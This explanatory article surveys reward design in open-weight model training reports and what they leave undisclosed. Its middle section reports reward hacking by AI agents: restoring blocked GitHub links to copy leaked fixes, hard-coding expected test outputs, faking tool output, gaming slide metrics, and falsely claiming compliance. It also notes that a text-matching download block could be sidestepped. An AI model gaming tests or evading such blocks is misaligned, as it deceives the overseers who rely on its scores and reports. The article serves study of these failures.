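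The penalty can't explain the whole difference, because Speciale trained only on reasoning data and DeepSeek added material and a reward method for mathematical proofs. DeepSeek does say that removing the length constraint improves performance. Even with the penalty, V3.2 often checked its own work repeatedly in tests of tool use until it ran out of its 128,000-token context.

Moonshot found a related problem it calls length overfitting, in which models trained under a fixed budget often fail to make good use of a larger one later. For K2.5, it introduced Toggle, which switches the budget on and off at regular intervals. While the budget is on, a correct answer that exceeds it earns nothing, but only if the model's success rate on that problem is above a set threshold. Moonshot bases each problem's budget on the lengths of correct answers at the start of training.

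Suppose the threshold is 50% and the budget is 20,000 tokens. Three of four attempts succeed, using 12,000, 18,000 and 30,000 tokens. With the budget on, the 30,000-token success earns 0 and gets an advantage of −0.5. With the budget off, it earns 1 and gets +0.25. If it had been the only success in the group, it would have kept its reward in both phases, because a 25% success rate is below the threshold. Failed attempts earn 0 whatever their length, so Toggle doesn't train the policy to fail in fewer tokens.

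When Moonshot tested Toggle on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, output fell by 25–30% on average with little effect on performance.

#### Language

DeepSeek gave a formula for R1's language-consistency reward but not for V3.2's. It also found that it helped keep V3.2's language consistent to have the policy choose only among the more likely tokens during training and to apply the same restriction when updating the policy. A stray word from another language will often be among the excluded tokens, so the reward has fewer mistakes to correct.

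#### Parallel work

K2.5 can act as an orchestrator that splits a task into parts and gives them to sub-agents working in parallel. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier checkpoints, and the orchestrator treats their answers like any other information from the environment. A wrong final answer doesn't show which agent made the mistake, so training all of them on it could penalize sub-agents that did their parts well.

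The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance

The performance term scores the final result. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything itself. The finish term rewards completed subtasks, because the orchestrator could otherwise earn the parallel reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do.

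Suppose the task is to list the opening years of 40 museums. Early in training, every attempt gets the final list wrong, so performance is 0. Moonshot doesn't say how it calculates the parallel score, so this example uses a tenth of a point per sub-agent, and sets both weights to 0.2:

| Attempt | Parallel | Finish | Reward without the finish term | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator works alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
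| Four sub-agents take ten museums each, and all finish | 0.4 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Ten sub-agents get vague instructions, and one finishes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With the finish term, the sensible division of work earns the highest reward. But an orchestrator could still earn 0.40 by asking ten sub-agents to look up the same museum. Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on performance.

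Moonshot also limits how long an attempt can take, using a measure it calls critical steps. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start four sub-agents, which then take 8, 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest job evenly between two sub-agents reduces the count to 16, but creating more sub-agents for the shorter jobs doesn't reduce it.

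On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts, the swarm of agents scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for K2.5 working alone, and Moonshot reports that the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster. These results show that parallel work helps on such tasks, but measuring how much the temporary rewards contributed would require a comparison with an orchestrator trained without them.

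## What do the reports say about models exploiting their rewards?

Moonshot rewarded finished subtasks in K2.5's training as a precaution against reward hacking. Other reports describe exploits that developers saw, mostly in 2026 and involving coding agents. Some only warn that a kind of grader is easy to fool. A developer that mentions no exploits may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

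### Coding agents that copied the fix

When a developer builds a coding task from an old GitHub issue, the fix is already public. Software projects use Git to record each version of their code. The agent starts from the version before the fix, but the record it receives may also contain later versions. An agent that finds the fix there can copy it, pass all the tests and earn a reward of 1 without working out what was wrong.

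*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports this behaviour in an experiment with Qwen3-32B. Xiaomi fixed the leak and says it did not find the behaviour in its own model.

The Qwen team knew about the leak when it trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, so it removed the later versions and the link to the original project. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says that agents still began to restore the link to GitHub or download the project again in the later stages of reinforcement learning. The team says this behavior emerged as the model became more capable, and that it knows of no earlier report of it.

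*Maco-RL* (2026), on training agents with a mixture of tasks, describes agents that got the missing code without the internet by copying it from another copy of the project left in the environment, such as an installed version. The researchers saw this in training and on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench.

GRPO reinforces this kind of copying most on hard tasks. Suppose eight agents try to fix a bug that is too hard for the current policy, and seven fail honestly while one downloads the fix. The mean reward is 0.125, so the copied fix gets an advantage of +0.875 and each honest attempt gets −0.125. If the other seven had solved the bug themselves, every advantage would be zero and GRPO would not reinforce the copying. Developers who remove easy tasks therefore remove the tasks on which GRPO reinforces cheating least.

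### How developers closed the leaks

Qwen blocks any tool call that contains both a link to a code repository and the name of a program that can download from it. The agent then gets a message explaining what it may not do. Qwen didn't want to cut off internet access altogether, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Qwen says its staff read trajectories afterwards and found the exploits "effectively eliminated". With the rule in place, the average attempt grew from 50 rounds to 130 during training, which Qwen takes as a sign that the model had learned to work on longer tasks.

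The result is encouraging, but the rule only matches text, so an agent could still reach the fix using text that doesn't contain both elements. Qwen also doesn't say how many trajectories its staff read. If they had read 100 and found no exploit, the true rate could still have been as high as 3%. Reinforcement learning can turn a rare exploit into a common one.

*Maco-RL* removes the leaked material itself, including the extra copies of the code. It also isolates the test files and restores them before scoring, so an agent can't raise its score by changing the tests.

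Xiaomi looked for leaks more systematically for a later model. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a "hack agent" tries known exploits on each environment before training and looks for new ones. Xiaomi fixes whatever the agent finds and runs it again, until the agent can't find a working exploit in any environment. This is much better than waiting for the policy to find the leaks. But the policy gets many attempts at each task and improves during training, so it may eventually find an exploit the hack agent missed.

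Xiaomi also tries to make the model less inclined to cheat. It collected cases from early experiments in which MiMo had exploited a task, for example by downloading a file that already contained the fix. MiMo then reflected on its faulty reasoning, rewrote that step and continued from the task description, which gave Xiaomi corrected examples to train on. This could help with leaks that nobody has found. But if a leak remains during reinforcement learning, the reward will encourage the model to use it again.

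The same leaks can inflate benchmark scores. Qwen says it removed the links, branches and version labels that could reveal the fix when it compared its model with others on software engineering benchmarks. In training, removing these was no longer sufficient once the model became capable enough. The comparison may still be fair, but Qwen's description doesn't rule out that some models copied fixes.

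### Precautions in Kimi K2 and the curve in GLM-4.5

Bai and colleagues describe a check for Kimi K2 answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For example, if a user asks for five suggestions and K2 gives four but says it gave five, a judge that doesn't check might accept the claim. The two prescriptive rubrics, against opening praise and self-justification, guard against similar ways of swaying the critic. Moonshot presents these as precautions and doesn't say how often K2 did these things.

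In a rare negative finding, Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* reports no clear evidence of reward hacking in the training curve for instruction following, where the reward and the benchmark score rise together over roughly 1,000 steps.

The GLM-4.5 curve is reasonable evidence against large-scale reward hacking. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit its graders, the reward should have risen while the benchmark score stalled or fell, as DeepSeek saw with R1's helpfulness reward.

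The GLM-4.5 curve can't rule out hacking on a smaller scale. Suppose the reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and three quarters of the gain comes from following instructions better and the rest from fooling the critique model. The benchmark score would still rise, and the two lines would look much the same. If the benchmark's grader had the same weaknesses as the training graders, even large-scale hacking could raise both. The curve also covers only instruction following, so it doesn't show whether GLM-4.5's coding agents copied fixes.

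For GLM-5, Zhipu did see an exploit, in the program that measures slides. The table lists the main statements together.

| Model or paper | Type of statement | What could earn undeserved reward | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Observed | Answers that appeal to the helpfulness reward model | Preference rewards only in the last 400 steps |
| Kimi K2 | Precaution | False claims of compliance, praise and self-justification | An extra check and two rubrics |
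| GLM-4.5 | No clear evidence found | Answers that fool the instruction-following graders | Rules combined with two kinds of model |
| GLM-5 | Observed | Slides that exploit the measuring program | Repairs to the program |
| GLM-5 | Precaution | Shortcuts in terminal tasks | An agent that revises the tasks |
| GLM-5 | Warning | Superficial patterns that outcome reward models favour | Three kinds of grader |
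| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Observed | Fixes downloaded from GitHub | A rule that blocks the downloads |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Observed in Qwen3-32B | Fixes left in the project's history | Closing the leak |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Observed | Fixes downloaded from the original project | A hack agent and corrected examples |
| Maco-RL | Observed | Fixes and spare copies of the code | Removing them and protecting the tests |

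Qwen looked for exploits in coding trajectories and published what it found, so this table doesn't show that Qwen's models cheat more than Moonshot's. Other developers who trained on the same kind of GitHub tasks probably encountered some of the same exploits.

### Do open-weight models cheat more after reinforcement learning?

Outside researchers can't inspect the training runs, but they can test the released models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two models with the same base, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, on tasks that an agent can exploit. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time.

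This is surprising because R1-Zero's rule-based rewards were meant to prevent reward hacking. But the comparison is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges. DeepSeek-V3 also had some reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's lack of fine-tuning may explain some of the gap.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three small Qwen models, then trained the same models with reinforcement learning in an environment built for studying reward hacking. They measured the effect on HumanEval, a separate set of short programming problems.

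| Model | Exploit rate before | Exploit rate after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (base model) | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (base model) | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after fine-tuning) | 17% |

The models cheated on HumanEval in different ways than in the training environment, so they had learned something more general than one trick. The models were small and the training environment made cheating easy, so the rates would probably be lower in a well-protected environment.

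According to a later paper's summary, *Countdown-Code* found that just 1% cheating examples in the fine-tuning data primes a model for severe hacking in reinforcement learning. Many developers select fine-tuning trajectories by whether the tests pass, and a copied fix passes them. A leak could therefore affect a model before reinforcement learning begins.

### SpecBench and the tests an agent can't see

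That later paper is by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, who work at the company Weco AI. They measure whether code that passes its tests also does what the user asked for. The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, but it never sees the held-out ones. The measure is:

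reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping rows, while a held-out test combines both in a single query. The specification requires the combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets.

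Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and an open-source agent framework called OpenCode. In OpenCode, they ran six open-weight models:

- DeepSeek-V3.2
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro
- Qwen3-Coder, for which they cite the Qwen3-Coder-Next report
- Kimi K2.5
- Kimi K2.6
- MiniMax-M2.7

All six models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The researchers plot each model's average gap against its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and report that weaker models had larger gaps, but they don't give separate figures for each model. In the combined results, OpenCode had the largest typical gap for most of the process, but this reflects the mix of models as well as the framework.

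Gaps also grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

The most extreme example came from Codex, which had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version only stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, so it passed 97% of those and none of the held-out ones. The search program that chose between versions selected the later one because it used only the visible score. No model's weights changed here, but a training algorithm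 that used only that score would also favor the later version.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, though they say it wasn't deliberate. That fits the usual definition, but such a gap may also mean that the model wasn't good enough to build the whole program.

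An experiment that added visible tests combining features suggests that both explanations are right. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the tests required it. The gap rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others.

Even with careful human supervision, a model's code can do worse on held-out tests than on visible ones. Zhao and colleagues also used a respected set of more than 900 test programs to test a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, because the tests used in its development contained only valid programs.

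### Terminal Wrench and the environments that agents can fool

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested environments instead of models. They took 1,860 terminal tasks from five public benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass the checks without doing the work. After more than 40,000 trials and a second round on the most promising candidates, they confirmed that 331 tasks, about 18%, were exploitable.

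The researchers used three closed models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and no open-weight ones. They asked the agents to cheat, so the results don't show how often any model would do so unprompted. But the results show that a capable agent can fool a substantial share of published checks, including those for 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Zhipu and Qwen use to evaluate their models.

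The dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits. In 2,243 of them, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071, it made up the expected output. One exploit can belong to several categories.

Bercovich and colleagues also tested whether a judge, GPT-5.4, could catch the exploits by rating how suspicious each trajectory was. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, it caught 82% of the exploits. When the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning and left only its actions, the judge caught 44%.

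Suppose 20 of every 1,000 training attempts are exploits. At the same rates, the judge would flag about 16 of them, along with 49 honest attempts. Penalizing every flagged attempt would therefore hit about three honest attempts for each exploit. It seems more sensible to use the flags to choose which attempts a person should read. The judge may also do worse in real training, because an agent that nobody told to cheat may be less explicit about it.

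*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two known exploits, a hidden solution and readable tests, in a revised set of 89 terminal tasks. This lets researchers record exactly when an agent cheats by using one, without asking it to cheat. The method detects only the planted exploits. The revised set also shows how hard it is to write good checks, since its maintainers had changed 28 of the tasks after users reviewed them.

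### Did programmatic checks remove the problem or move it?

Programmatic checks have mostly changed how models can exploit their rewards on checkable tasks. They removed the particular weakness that DeepSeek saw in neural reward models, but a policy can now score well by finding a leaked fix or by doing only what the tests cover.

The move was still worthwhile, because a leak is easier to repair than a flawed reward model. Xiaomi can remove a leaked fix without collecting new preferences or retraining a reward model, and no later attempt can then use it. Copying also tends to leave evidence, such as a command that downloaded the fix, whereas an answer that a reward model overrates may look just like a good one.

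The exploits are hard to fix because there are so many environments. Bercovich and colleagues found that the exploits depended on the individual task, not the shared software that runs it, so one repair won't fix them all. If 18% of GLM-5's more than 10,000 software environments were exploitable, there would be about 1,800 separate faults. The real share could be lower, since tests that came with an accepted fix may be harder to exploit than tests written for a benchmark. Missing requirements, like the compiler's failure to reject invalid programs, are even harder to find because the trajectory shows nothing suspicious.

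The original problem remains for tasks that no program can check. *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing score-only reward models with a generative reward model that follows a rubric. The policy acts as this judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other skills. DeepSeek says that this makes the scoring "highly robust" and requires few human annotations, but gives no measurement to support this. Because the judge and the policy are the same network, they may share blind spots. If the policy treats a flawed argument as sound when writing it, it will probably do the same when grading it.

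## What do the reports leave out?

To repeat one of these training runs, an outsider would need the graders, the weight of each reward, and the error rate of the tests. The table covers ten such items in four reports. "Not found" means the report's account of training has nothing on the item. "Evaluation only" means the developer gives the information for its benchmark tests but not for its rewards. A dash means no claim either way.

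| Item | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Weights for combining rewards | — | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Judge model and prompt | Partly | Evaluation only | Not found | Evaluation only |
| Agreement of judges with people | — | Not found | Not found | Evaluation only |
| Rubric texts | Partly | Not found | Not found | Evaluation only |
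| Annotators and their instructions | Partly | Partly | Not found | Partly |
| Suppliers of data and environments | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Error rate of tests | — | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Penalties for side effects or exceeding instructions | — | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Experiments that change only the reward | — | Not found | Not found | Not found |

No cell says "Disclosed". Kimi K2 does best on rubrics because Moonshot printed five of them.

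Qwen3-Coder has no column because, without a full report, it would probably contain little except "Not found".

### Plenty of mathematics, but not for the reward

A report can include many equations without stating what earns a reward. The equations may give only the training objective, which describes how rewards change the model's weights, and omit the formula that determines the rewards.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a complete training objective, but leaves settings such as the clipping limit as symbols. For reasoning and agent tasks, it says only that the reward combines a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. Without their relative weights, a reader can't tell what behaviour these parts encourage together.

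Suppose one agent passes the tests after writing 60,000 tokens and another gives up after 5,000. Passing earns 1, and the penalty is an invented amount per 1,000 tokens:

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Slow success | Quick failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Doubling the penalty makes it better for the agent to give up. DeepSeek surely avoided a penalty as clumsy as the doubled one, but its description fits both.

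The report's wording is also imprecise. It says that "a set of reward models" scores each output, and its evaluation section mentions a "length constraint reward model". These terms may refer to the rules it lists, or DeepSeek may have trained a model to do some of the scoring.

*GLM-4.5* has the opposite problem. It gives exact reward formulas for function calls, but its objective for search and coding agents is incomplete.

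### An objective that always equals zero

Zhipu writes that it samples several attempts at each problem and optimizes the policy with respect to this quantity, averaged over problems:

(1 / number of attempts) × sum of (reward − mean reward of the group)

These differences are the same as GRPO's advantages, which always add up to zero. The quantity is therefore the same however good or bad the policy is, so optimizing it would never change the model.

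The missing part is a term that contains the policy's own probabilities. In the simplest textbook version, each difference is multiplied by the logarithm of the probability of that attempt:

(1 / number of attempts) × sum of (reward − mean reward) × log(probability of the attempt)

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds. A change in the weights that raises the successful attempt's log-probability by 0.1 raises this objective by about 0.019, while the same increase for a failed attempt lowers it by about 0.006. The algorithm can therefore increase the objective by changing the weights to make the successful attempt more likely and the failed ones less likely.

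The omission is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, since a model trained on the printed formula would have learned nothing. But without the missing term, readers can't tell, for example, whether training used clipping or gave long attempts more weight than short ones. In tests on a smaller model, Zhipu found that code training converged faster when it averaged over tokens rather than whole responses, but it doesn't say which average it used for GLM-4.5's agents.

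*GLM-5* reprints the formula almost word for word, but then supplies the missing term in a second formula:

average over tokens of f(ratio) × advantage × log(current probability)

The ratio compares a token's current probability with its probability when the agent wrote it. The function f leaves the ratio unchanged within a set range and replaces it with zero outside that range, so the algorithm ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much.

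Zhipu doesn't give the range it allowed for the ratio of new to old token probability in agent training. With the limits it used for reasoning, 0.8 and 1.28, a token whose probability has gone from 0.10 to 0.12 still counts, while one that has gone to 0.15 or 0.05 doesn't. If the token that fell to 0.05 came from a successful attempt, ordinary clipping would still let training raise its probability. Zhipu may have used either method for GLM-4.5, since the formula doesn't show which.

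GLM-5 also doesn't define the advantage in its second formula. The reprinted formula suggests that the advantage is computed by subtracting the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation as in the reasoning stage, but the report doesn't confirm this.

### The unnamed annotation vendors

For GLM-5's reasoning training, Zhipu combined open datasets in mathematics and science with collections it developed with "external annotation vendors". Vendors also helped write science and mathematics questions that a model should answer with tools. *GLM-5* doesn't name the vendors or say how many questions they supplied. It also doesn't describe their annotators or the annotators' instructions.

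The vendors' accuracy matters because training on a wrong reference answer penalizes correct solutions.

One of Zhipu's filters should remove many of these errors. It keeps maths and science problems that the earlier GLM-4.7 rarely or never solves but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, can solve. Suppose GLM-4.7 fails on 240 questions, and 50 of them have wrong reference answers. If the stronger models solve 114 of the 190 sound questions and match the wrong reference answer on only one of the other 50, the filter keeps 115 questions, and the share with wrong answers falls from about 21% to below 1%.

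The filter can't remove mistakes that the stronger models share with the annotators, or ambiguous questions where a strong model happens to choose the expected reading. A vendor could also sell similar questions to several competing developers, whose models would then learn the same mistakes. Without the vendors' names, outsiders can't check whether this happens.

Zhipu is much more open about its other sources. It names the programming site Codeforces and the public datasets TACO and SYNTHETIC-2-RL, so anyone can inspect that material. It also describes who worked on some of its tests. Graduate students trained in translation studies prepared and checked 1,220 translation samples, and native speakers from several countries contributed to a set of 141 dialogues.

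*GLM-4.5* lists some of the qualities annotators considered when comparing answers, but doesn't identify the annotators or include their guidelines. *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't describe any annotators. It also doesn't name the web search services its search agent trained with, although these determine which pages the agent can find.

### Named judges for tests, unnamed judges for rewards

Zhipu's *GLM-5* names judge models for evaluation but not for reasoning training. The evaluation judges include GPT-5.2 for Humanity's Last Exam (a set of difficult academic questions), Gemini 3 Pro for the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas, and GPT-4.1 for translation. For reasoning training, the report mentions only "domain and source-specific judge models or evaluation systems" that return a pass or a fail.

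Zhipu chose its BrowseComp judge for its agreement with people. The report doesn't compare training rewards with human judgments in this way, though it would be surprising if the company took less care over the rewards.

The checks on evaluation judges show what Zhipu could have published. Zhipu compared an agent's checklist verdicts on websites with those of experts, and also had the agent and the experts rank eight models on website building. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.857, where 1 means identical. Moving one model three places, and shifting the three models it passes by one place each, would give that result. A judge like this can separate strong models from weak ones but may misorder models of similar quality. Training often depends on such close comparisons, because all the attempts in a group come from almost the same model.

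Developers could measure the error rate of tests in a similar way. If engineers read 200 coding attempts that passed and found 10 were wrong, they would estimate an error rate of 5%, and the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 9%. They would also need to read some failed attempts to find correct work that the tests rejected. This might take a few weeks, which is a small effort compared with building 10,000 environments.

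The reports on GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 give no such figure.

### No described penalty for doing too much

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the date format in an invoice program. The agent fixes it, then updates three libraries and deletes a folder of old logs to save space. All the tests pass, so the agent receives a reward of 1.

Pass-to-pass tests would lower the reward if a new library version broke an existing feature, but they wouldn't detect the missing logs or penalize a harmless update the user never requested.

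*GLM-4.5*, *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *GLM-5* don't describe a penalty for actions like deleting the wrong folder. The penalties they do describe are for malformed calls and long responses, so a short, correctly formatted command that deletes the wrong folder wouldn't trigger them.

The developers may well use penalties that they haven't described. Some are easy to build. For example, a program can compare the files before and after an attempt and flag any change outside the part of the project that the task concerns. Deciding which part that is can be difficult, because a good fix sometimes requires changes in unexpected places. Another option is to list forbidden behaviour in the rubrics, as the simulated-tools paper *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* does.

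This may be the most important gap in the table for users, because a deleted folder may be impossible to recover, while a wrong answer from a search agent wastes some time.

### Which change produced the gain?

GLM-5 scores far higher than GLM-4.5 on agent benchmarks, and its rewards are more elaborate. It's tempting to connect the two, but almost everything else changed as well:

| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
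|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 355 billion | 744 billion |
| Training tokens for the base model | 23 trillion | 28.5 trillion |
| Longest context in training | About 128,000 tokens | About 200,000 tokens |
| Main post-training method | Separate experts, then one model | Successive stages, then distillation |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.2% | 77.8% |
| BrowseComp | 26.4% | 62.0% |

The larger model might have gained several points even without the new rewards, which might also have helped the old model. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

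Some of the gain in benchmark scores doesn't come from training. With the same weights, GLM-5's BrowseComp score rose from 55.3% to 62.0% when Zhipu kept only the five most recent tool results in full. It reached 75.9% when the software also cleared the whole tool history each time the context grew too long. DeepSeek-V3.2's BrowseComp score rose from 51.4% to 67.6% when its software discarded old tool calls.

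Even the size of the improvement depends on the benchmark. GLM-5 scored four points higher than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have been public for years. On SWE-rebench, which keeps adding recent GitHub issues, GLM-5 solved 42.1% and GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%, a gap well within the reported margin of error. With five attempts per task, GLM-4.7 solved 56.3% and GLM-5 solved 50.0%. All the five-attempt figures fit a set of 48 tasks, which would make the difference three tasks. *GLM-5* cites these results as evidence that the model generalizes to new problems. They reasonably support that claim about its overall ability, but they are weak evidence of progress since GLM-4.7.

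To measure the effect of a reward, a developer would train two copies of a model with the same tasks, algorithm and amount of compute, changing only the grader. The developer would then test both copies on tasks that neither grader had scored.

Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* and *GLM-5* reports include controlled experiments, but none on rewards. *GLM-4.5* has training curves from a smaller model for choices such as problem difficulty, response length and data quality. *GLM-5* compares four designs for the part of the model that looks back over earlier text, each after training on the same 190 billion tokens.

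DeepSeek's experiment with synthetic tasks changed the tasks rather than the grader. DeepSeek's Speciale variant used both a weaker length penalty and different training data.

This is partly because repeating all of post-training with another reward would be very expensive. Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both compared rewards using small models, which are much cheaper to train.

The developers have published at least two narrow experiments of this kind, one on R1's language-consistency reward and one on Kimi K2.5's on-and-off token budget. Both concern the form of a response. Answering the larger question of whether an agent learns better from tests or from a judge requires the same method.

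### What more open and less open releases look like

Some releases, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder, reveal less than the reports in the table, while others reveal more. Ai2 published the training data and code for its Olmo 3 models, and Prime Intellect published the reinforcement learning environments for INTELLECT-3. Each environment includes the program that calculates the reward, so outsiders can use it to score their own attempts.

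Zhipu falls between the two. Its training framework, slime, is open source, which helps readers fill in the incomplete objective. But *GLM-5* explains that each kind of agent task has its own reward program, which runs as a separate service and connects to the framework, so publishing the framework doesn't reveal the rewards.

Zhipu has also become less open about one of its tests. It published all 52 tasks from the coding benchmark it made for GLM-4.5, along with every trajectory. For GLM-5 it used a larger successor, which it describes as internal, and it printed one sample task, a drawing program with a three-item checklist. Grading, which human experts did for the earlier benchmark, is now automatic.

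*GLM-5* and *DeepSeek-V3.2* don't explain why they leave out their graders. Competition is an obvious possible reason, since a good set of environments takes months to build and rivals could copy it in a day. Contracts with vendors may forbid publication. Publishing is also risky because tests and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass the tests from memory.

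These reasons apply mainly to tasks and answers. They are less convincing for summary figures, because a developer could publish the weight of its length penalty or the error rate of its tests without revealing any tasks.

### Did review and revision help?

DeepSeek's paper on R1 probably gives the most detailed account of rewards from any of these developers. It appeared in *Nature* in 2025, and its revised version answers several of the questions in the table. It gives the formula for R1-Zero's reward, names the model whose choices were used to train the helpfulness reward, and reports the number of preference pairs and how many training steps used the preference rewards.

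Journal review may have prompted some of this detail. But R1's main contribution was a training method, which the paper had to explain to be useful, whereas the later reports cover a whole product. R1 was also trained without tools, so the paper doesn't cover the hardest items, such as side effects.

Moonshot revised the Kimi K2 report in February 2026, but the July 2025 edition already referred readers to the published rubrics.

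### Do the 2026 reports disclose more?

The newer reports disclose more about how developers build tasks and about what went wrong. Qwen3-Coder had a blog post, while Qwen3-Coder-Next has a full report, which describes agents that downloaded the answer. *GLM-5* explains how Zhipu filters search questions and handles crashed sandboxes. It also describes how the model cheated when making slides, by cutting off text that was too long or manipulating the spacing to satisfy the measurements used to score them. *GLM-4.5* contains much less about all of this.

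Disclosure about judges and preferences has improved little. GLM-5's report discloses less than GLM-4.5's about what its graders were trained on, and DeepSeek-V4's report includes no measurements of its new judge.

The difference may reflect what is easy to describe. A pipeline for building environments has clear steps and impressive numbers, and an exploit makes a good story once the developer has fixed it. Reward weights and judge prompts probably change many times during a project, and readers who saw a table of the final values would ask why the developer chose them.
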